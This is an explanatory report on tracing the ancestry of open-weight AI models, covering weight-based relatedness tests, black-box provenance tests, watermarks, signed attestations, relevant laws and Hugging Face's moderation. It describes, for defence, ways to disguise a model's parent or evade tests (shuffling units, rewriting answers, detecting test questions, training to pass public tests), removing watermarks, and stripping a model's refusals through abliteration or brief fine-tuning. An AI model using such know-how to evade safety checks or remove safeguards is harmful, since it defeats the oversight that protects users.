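The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers had trained the models themselves, mostly from a few image classifiers, and told the program how many families to look for. The program must also be told whether each model was at the broad or the specialised stage of training, since kurtosis moves in opposite directions in the two stages. On five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the program got all but one link right, but only after the researchers classed those versions as broad training.

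*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) calls for a map of all public models, built by inferring each model's ancestry, function and performance from its weights. Casper and colleagues also want such a map, but the Hub is still too large for current methods.

### Testing whether two models are related

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models were trained independently, with a known rate of false alarms. A tester can use it on one suspicious pair without a map of how other models are related.

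The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units, the small processing elements inside each layer. This order is arbitrary because swapping two units, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. Training starts from random weights, so chance determines each unit's position. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. Paired units are usually in the same position if one model came from the other, but their order is random if the models started from separate random weights.

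With five units, a perfect match would happen by chance once in 120 tries. Real layers have thousands of units, so a perfect match by chance is extremely unlikely. For each layer, the test calculates a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well, and then combines the values from all layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One related pair was Llama 2 and Llemma, which developers made by training Llama 2 on 750 billion more tokens. The p-value for that pair was below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent.

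P-values this small matter because the hub has 3.2 million models. If a tester compared Plover-Stories with all of them and accepted any p-value below 0.01, about 32,000 unrelated models would appear related by chance. A much stricter threshold would exclude nearly all of these and still identify related models like Llemma.

The researchers also trained two models with the same design and data but different random starting weights, to see whether similar training would cause a false alarm. They ran four tests on the pair at each of four stages. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which isn't surprising among so many.

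Somebody who wants to hide a model's parent can defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units. The model gives the same answers, but unit 1 no longer matches unit 1. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test around a layer found in many language models, which computes

*D*(σ(*Gx*) ⊙ *Ux*)

Here *x* is the layer's input, *D*, *G* and *U* are weight matrices, σ is a fixed function, and ⊙ multiplies the two results unit by unit. If someone shuffles the rows of *G*, they have to shuffle the rows of *U* in the same way, or the model's answers will change. The second test matches units once using *Gx* and once using *Ux*, then checks whether the two matchings agree. The matchings should agree for related models even after shuffling.

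The researchers also tried a tougher disguise, replacing layers of a Llama 2 descendant, one at a time, with newly trained imitations. The second test still detected the relationship in all 32 trials. Its false-alarm rate has no mathematical guarantee, but it was as expected on the 141 unrelated pairs. A more determined attacker might still evade the test.

The second test also works on models of different sizes. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had probably used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, so it could help trace the origins of pruned models, for which the Hub has no label.

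Neither test can distinguish a parent from a sibling. If Plover-Stories were related to Heron-Support, it could be a child of Heron-Support, a child of Heron-Chat or a descendant of some model that Northfield never released. A merge of two Heron models would probably appear related to the whole family. Casper and colleagues list measuring each parent's contribution as an unsolved problem.

### A leaked model with an undeclared parent

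Zhu and colleagues applied the basic test to Miqu-70B, a leaked language model from Mistral. They suspected that it descended from Meta's Llama 2-70B. The two models have the same architecture, but that alone is weak evidence of descent because developers often reuse a successful design.

The test gave a p-value below about 10⁻³⁰⁷ for Miqu and Llama 2-70B. Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B have the same architecture as Llama 2-70B, but their p-values against it were 0.571 and 0.539, as expected for unrelated models. A shared architecture therefore can't explain Miqu's match with Llama 2-70B.

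Mistral's own account agreed with this finding. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had already acknowledged in 2024 that the company trained Miqu from Llama 2, so the dispute over the model's origin was short. Miqu is therefore a useful check on the test, because his admission is separate evidence from the weights.

If Mistral had denied the connection, it could have pointed out that the test doesn't show which model came first or rule out a common ancestor. Release dates would have settled which came first, and a common ancestor would have meant that Mistral had unreleased weights from Meta. To defend itself convincingly, Mistral would have needed evidence such as saved copies of the model from early in training, going back to random weights.

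### Comparing the answers

Weights are available for anything on the Hub, but commercial services also use derived models. Suppose a clinic pays for an online chatbot and suspects it is Heron-Chat under another name. The clinic can only send it prompts and read the answers.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for this situation. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only to a limited extent, so a derived model should agree with its parent unusually often. Since unrelated models also agree on easy questions, the test measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models. Here is an invented result for 1,000 prompts:

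| Model compared with the chatbot | Same next word |
|---|---|
| Heron-Chat, the suspected parent | 620 |
| Control A | 470 |
| Control B | 455 |
| Control C | 410 |

Heron-Chat is 15 percentage points ahead of the closest control. If each prompt is an independent trial, the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points, so the lead is nearly seven standard errors and hard to explain by chance. If Heron-Chat had agreed only 490 times, its lead would have been 2 points, less than one standard error, and the clinic could not have drawn a conclusion. Making three comparisons also increases the probability of a false match. One simple correction divides the acceptable error rate by three, so an overall limit of 5% becomes about 1.7% for each comparison.

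The result depends on choosing good controls. If all three controls were old models and the chatbot and Heron-Chat were both new, the two new models might agree simply because newer models know more of the right answers. A distilled model might also resemble its teacher closely enough to pass as a descendant. That resemblance could reveal an influence the weights don't show, but the clinic couldn't tell whether the vendor had copied the teacher's weights or its answers.

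Long further training can weaken a model's resemblance to its ancestor. When Zhu and colleagues compared next-word probabilities directly, without controls, CodeLlama differed more from its ancestor Llama 2 than two independently trained models did. Quantisation at 4 or 8 bits should weaken the resemblance much less, since it mostly preserves behaviour. A merged model may resemble each of its parents only moderately, which would make each parent harder to confirm.

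A vendor could also disguise the chatbot by rewriting its answers. *Stemma* (2026) presents a newer test that allows for ordinary differences in how two services run a model. The tester needs the suspected parent's exact scores for possible next words, but only text from the suspect. The method assumes that nobody has set up the suspect to detect the test questions or alter its answers to them, so it can't be relied on to catch a vendor who expects to be tested.

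*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests of whether a suspect model descends from another model. They give exact p-values and don't require access to the suspect's weights. Models tend to memorize text from late in training better than earlier text, so if the suspect's memorization of Heron-Chat's training data follows the order of that data, it probably descends from Heron-Chat. Northfield hasn't published the training data, so it could run the tests privately but the clinic couldn't. The tests also require either a large amount of text from the suspect or retraining several models.

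### Watermarks planted before release

A developer can make a model easier to identify later by planting a watermark, a hidden signal. Some watermarks adjust how software picks each word, but anyone running an open-weight model can turn that adjustment off. Others are in the model's weights. For example, a developer might train the model to complete a secret random string, then give a suspect model the beginning and see whether it produces the rest.

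According to Casper and colleagues, common watermarks for identifying a model's output can become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning. Some watermarks are much harder to remove, but distillation or a combination of attacks may still defeat them. Hardly anyone has tested how well watermarks survive several changes in a row, as happened to the Heron family.

A watermark also has to be in place before the model spreads. Casper and colleagues found no mention of watermarks or any other way of tracing a model in the technical reports they examined from leading developers. Some developers may use watermarks without saying so, but an outsider can't check for one without knowing its secret string.

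### Hashes, signatures and attestations

The methods so far reconstruct a history that nobody recorded or that somebody recorded falsely. Cryptography can protect a record made at the time.

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. With a secure hash function, changing a single weight gives a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly make another file with the same code. A digital signature connects a file or statement to the holder of a secret key. An attestation is a signed statement about how a model was made, ideally from the system that made it.

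| Record | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | This file is identical to the one that produced the hash | Who made the file, and how |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed exactly this file or statement | Whether the statement is true |
| Training attestation | The signing system reported these inputs, this process and this output | Whether the system was trustworthy, and whether the result is safe |

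A hash is useless for recognising a modified copy. Heron-Duet and Heron-Duet-GGUF would have unrelated hashes even though their weights are nearly the same.

A signature can authenticate a false statement. Deskhand could sign a card saying that it had trained Heron-Support from random weights, and the signature would be valid. It would show that the statement came from Deskhand's key, which would help Northfield hold Deskhand to it. But it would not be evidence that the statement was true, and a weight test could still prove it false.

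An attestation is stronger if Deskhand can't write it alone. Suppose Deskhand trains Heron-Support on a service that records the job automatically:

```
input_weights: northfield/Heron-Chat, hash a41c...
input_data: deskhand/support-chats, hash 90fe...
program: finetune.py, hash 37bd...
output_weights: hash c825...
signed_by: training service
```

If mixbench's merge had a similar record, a reader could check that `c825...` appeared among its inputs. The records would form a chain, with each output hash matching an input to the next step. The branch through Plover-Stories would still be missing unless its maker had also kept a record.

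Erfan and colleagues describe several systems of this kind. AIBoMGen produces a signed bill of materials during training, including hashes and details of the computing environment. Atlas adds protected areas of a processor and public logs to make records harder to forge or replace unnoticed. AICert uses security hardware to tie the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished model. Anyone relying on these records still has to trust the hardware and the software that takes the measurements.

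Other researchers are trying to prove mathematically that a developer followed a particular training process, without revealing the data. Casper and colleagues say that these proofs currently require too much computation to be practical for large models. The proofs also work better for simple claims, such as that a developer left out certain data, than for claims about complicated safety training.

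A developer can't honestly add a training attestation after the fact. Deskhand could sign a description of last year's training today, but the signature would only show what Deskhand says now. An uploader with something to hide can also leave out the attestation, which looks normal as long as most models don't have one.

### A proven parent and an unsafe model

Recovering a model's complete history would not establish that the model is safe. For example, the March 2025 metadata includes huihui-ai/QwQ-32B-abliterated, which names Qwen/QwQ-32B as its parent. That declaration is presumably correct, and a weight test would very probably confirm that the model came from Qwen's release. But the model has the tag "uncensored", and the uploader advertises it as a version with its refusals removed.

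A tiny p-value means that a tester can be confident two models are related, not that they behave alike. Llemma's was as extreme as those of models with much less further training. A signed record of every step wouldn't show whether the models behave alike either. An attestation could accurately list Heron-Chat as the input, 100 harmless examples as the data and an ordinary training script as the program, and the resulting model might still have lost most of its refusals.

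A matching hash, by contrast, shows that two files are identical rather than just related. Northfield's results apply to a user's copy of Heron-Chat if it has the same hash as the file Northfield tested and the user runs it with the same settings. Heron-Support's hash would not match, so users would have to test it separately even if they had perfect proof that it came from Heron-Chat.

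## Who should keep the record and what it should contain

Comparing weights can identify a model's parent when the metadata doesn't list it, but only a record made at the time can show which tests the developer ran. As of December 2026, the law requires some kind of record from a few large developers and almost nothing from the people who modify their models.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act reaches furthest. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Article 53 gives the providers of these models four duties:

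- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties but not the others. Chae and colleagues explain that, to qualify, the provider must also publish information about the model's architecture and use, which a model card can often supply. This gives developers a reason to write a card, although the card needn't mention safety tests. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

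Suppose Heron-Chat has 7 billion weights and Northfield trained it on 10 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the training compute is

6 × weights × tokens = 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 4.2 × 10²³ operations

Heron-Chat is therefore a general-purpose model, but far below the threshold for systemic risk. Northfield's terms ban medical advice, so it is doubtful that they count as free and open-source. Northfield may have to produce more documentation than if it had dropped the ban and used Apache 2.0.

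Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose Deskhand made three training passes over 40,000 examples of 500 tokens each. Training on those 60 million tokens takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Deskhand would have to do about 56,000 times as much training to reach the threshold, and even then its duties would cover only its own modification.

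California's SB 53 has a much higher threshold. According to Chae and colleagues, it requires developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They argue that it misses most open-weight models, because the few models known or expected to pass the compute threshold were closed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require safety frameworks and incident reports from large frontier developers with revenue above the same level, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

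If all four models in the Heron family are available in the EU, their makers would owe the following:

| Uploader | EU AI Act, as a model provider | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield | Copyright policy and public training-data summary; probably technical documentation too | Nothing, since Heron-Chat is about 240 times too small |
| Deskhand | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mixbench | Nothing, since merging involves no training | Nothing |
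| Smallbits | Nothing, since quantising adds almost no compute | Nothing |

Compute thresholds spare hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but they are a poor guide to which changes affect safety. In the experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, training on 100 list requests undid much of a model's safety training and took even less compute than Deskhand's fine-tuning. People can also remove a model's refusals by editing its weights, without further training.

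None of the three laws requires a hub to collect or check metadata. For now, a broader duty to keep records would have to come from the hub's own rules.

### What a hub could require at upload

The simplest rule would be to reject any model with a blank parent or licence field. The parent field would need an "original model" option, which Northfield could choose for Heron-Chat. The maker of Plover-Stories would then have to name a parent or make a false claim, which a weight comparison could expose.

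This rule addresses the largest known gap in the chain, which is that uploaders leave out parent models. Chen and colleagues found that 68.5% of true links were on record. If the rule raised that share to 95%, the chance of a complete three-link chain would rise from about 32% to 86%. The rule would not help with parents that disappear later.

Requiring uploaders to state a licence would help less, because an uploader in a hurry could choose Apache 2.0 from the menu, as Deskhand did. The Hub could compare the choice with the parent's licence and warn of any difference. But for custom terms like Northfield's, an automated check could do little more than prompt Deskhand to read them.

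A hub could also store a checksum, or hash, of the parent's weights. Like a commit identifier, it would show which version Deskhand used and reveal whether a stranger had taken over Northfield's name. The hub could then warn everyone whose model came from a version with a known flaw. But anyone can copy the checksum of a reputable model they never used. The warnings might also achieve little, since Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open-weight model works only if downstream developers adopt it.

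More relation types would correct the labels on converted files such as mlx-community/Qwen3-0.6B, and a separate field for a teacher model would record distillation. Splitting `finetune` into full training and adapter-style training might be the most useful change for safety. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, full training made some models much easier to jailbreak, while adapter-style training hardly did. Even a correct label wouldn't show whether a particular model still refuses harmful requests.

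Chen and colleagues want hubs to display a bill of materials for every model, covering its history, licence, dependencies, performance and risks. A company could then check thousands of models with one program instead of reading thousands of cards. However, a bill of materials can't include facts that nobody recorded. The researchers found no performance results for 83% of the models in their audit, and results for risks are probably rarer.

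Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that, unlike the other proposals, covers how a model behaves. It also has lines for the parent's exact version, the method of merging, and any model that wrote or judged the training examples. It includes a notice to people who build on the model that its safety results apply only to that release. If Deskhand's card followed the template, it couldn't present Northfield's refusal rate as Deskhand's own.

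The template is less clear about when Deskhand must repeat the tests. One line requires new evaluations for any fine-tuned or redistributed model. Another gives spot checks as the minimum after fine-tuning, and a third requires a full repeat only after "significant modifications". Deskhand could reasonably think that 40,000 short examples were not significant. It would make more sense to run the spot checks every time and use the results to decide whether the model needs full testing.

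### Cost to hobbyists

Chen and colleagues found one small language model, Novaciano/BAHAMUTH-PURGED-3.2-1B, with 65 declared parents. A hobbyist is unlikely to enter 65 checksums, let alone research 65 safety histories. A rule requiring both for every parent might discourage people from sharing experiments like this.

Software could do much of the record-keeping. A merging program already needs a list of the models it combines, so it could write their names, versions and checksums into the metadata. Training software could do the same for the parent model and the datasets. Hubs could then carry this information forward to each new model, as Chae and colleagues suggest. People would still have to enter anything the software can't detect, such as which chatbot wrote half of Deskhand's conversations.

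Safety tests are harder to automate at the uploader's expense, but a hub might pay for brief ones. If a spot check of a small text model took ten minutes on a chip that costs $3 an hour, each check would cost 50 cents, and checking 1,000 models a day would cost $500. Checking the largest models would cost far more. Uploaders could train their models to pass a fixed public test, so the hub would need to keep some questions secret.

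Another way to limit the burden is to require more from the makers of widely used models. Chae and colleagues suggest linking duties to training compute, benchmark performance or the scale of deployment. Tse and colleagues want to concentrate on the most capable open-weight models without hindering everyone else. Chen and colleagues' figures show that a small number of parent models receive most of the downloads, which supports this approach. A hub could fill in basic fields for every model and require a full safety card only from the makers of popular parent models.

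Download counts would be an awkward trigger, however. They rise only after people have started using a model, so the first users would get a model that nobody had been required to test. An uploader could also stay below the limit by putting each quantised version in its own repository. Download counts are also a poor guide to whether a model has the most dangerous capabilities.

### Empty forms and false assurance

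Compulsory fields can produce a lot of worthless text. Most of the risk sections that Rao and colleagues found were blank templates, which would have satisfied a rule that every card must have a risk section.

Chae and colleagues' template partly addresses this by offering answers such as "unknown" and "not tested". A statement that nobody tested the model is more useful than a vague warning, and it takes seconds to write. Some uploaders will still tick "yes" because it looks better. Requiring the test's name, date and results would make a false answer harder to invent and easier to check.

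Chae and colleagues also worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer meets formal requirements without making a model safer. They think a form should contain only enough detail to alert the model's users. By that standard, their own template is probably too long for small projects.

Even accurate warnings may not change what people do. Nguyen and colleagues found models with public security warnings in more than 21,000 places in open-source code. They looked for recurring patterns in how 1,156 Python files from 817 projects used these models, and none of the patterns included a check on the model's origin. Some developers also turned off security settings. The method would miss rare checks and any that a company made outside its code, but the findings suggest that many developers either never look at the warnings or ignore them.

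A warning would probably work better in the software that loads the model. If smallbits's file came from a parent with a known flaw, the software could stop until the user confirms. Chae and colleagues similarly suggest requiring users to acknowledge the safety information when they download a model.

A badge could make users too confident. If the Hub put a green tick on every complete record, many people would assume the model was safe. Chae and colleagues' template opens with a statement that it does not guarantee safe use, but few people will read that statement if they see the tick first. A label such as "parent confirmed, safety not tested" would be less misleading.

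### Uploaders who move elsewhere

Strict rules can also drive models to another site. After payment processors pressed Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to change its rules, it announced a ban on models of real people. Its users then organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

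Those users were about to lose their models, which is a much stronger reason to move than having to fill in two more fields. Most people also want others to find their work, and the Hub has the largest audience. The people most likely to leave are those with something to hide, and a record would be most useful for their models.

Moving a model to a new repository can also separate it from its commit history, because the new repository starts with its own first commit. If hubs shared the checksums of models they had removed, they could recognise exact copies but not altered files.

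### What Hugging Face removes

A hub can also take a model down. According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model whose refusals have been removed may not break that rule, since its maker could have had another purpose.

Before uploading anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, Hugging Face users must also take steps to reduce that risk, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Hugging Face may also restrict models case by case even if they don't clearly fall into a forbidden category, but ConductAtlas notes that the policy gives no criteria or procedure for these decisions. In an older account of its approach, *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the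 company favours weighing the tensions in each context.

Judging each case separately has led to results that are hard to explain. The altered GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed in October had "for offensive cyber" in its name. Hugging Face kept the same uploader's other version, which lacked that phrase and requires users to accept conditions before downloading it. Stokel-Walker also found models from other uploaders openly marketed for cyberattacks, including one whose makers claim it produced working ransomware in tests. These models make it harder to conclude that Hugging Face objects to the advertising more than to the missing refusals. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed only the one GLM-5.3 version.

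Enforcement against sexual deepfakes also looks incomplete. In *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Stan (2026) describes a European watchdog's test of nine leading image tools on the Hub. Seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. The watchdog also found that only 3% of tools had any moderation. In *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the news site Transformer reports that after it sent Hugging Face links to models for making such images, the company removed only some of them.

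Removing models because of how uploaders describe them could make the metadata less informative. An uploader who wants to keep a refusal-removed model on the Hub could delete "abliterated" from its name and tags, and readers would lose their clearest warning. Hugging Face could avoid rewarding this by testing suspicious models, whatever their names.

Anyone can report a repository from its menu. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists the possible reasons as an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or something else. The report opens a public discussion, so later visitors may see the complaint. There is no specific category for a falsely stated parent model, but a user could report one under "other".

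Takedowns, like deletions by owners, create gaps in the chain of derivation. Hugging Face could remove the weights but keep a short public entry that lists the model's name, parent and checksum and explains why the model was removed. People with a quantised copy could then find out that the original had broken the rules.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, which runs the Hub, for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the platform would stay open to models from every builder and wouldn't require Nvidia's chips.

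Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face has not closed. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) said in late October that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt rivals. *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still expected to finish in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

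The October takedown is poor evidence that the sale has changed the content policy. It came a month after the agreement, but Hugging Face gave no reason for it and Nvidia didn't yet own the company. Nvidia's promise to welcome every model builder doesn't settle what should happen to models modified to stop refusing requests, or which fields an uploader must fill in.

Nvidia also publishes its own models on the Hub. If the sale goes through, Nvidia will control the rules for documenting and ranking models while competing under them. Outsiders could check for favouritism more easily if the Hub published its rules and let anyone download the full metadata, including entries for models it had removed.
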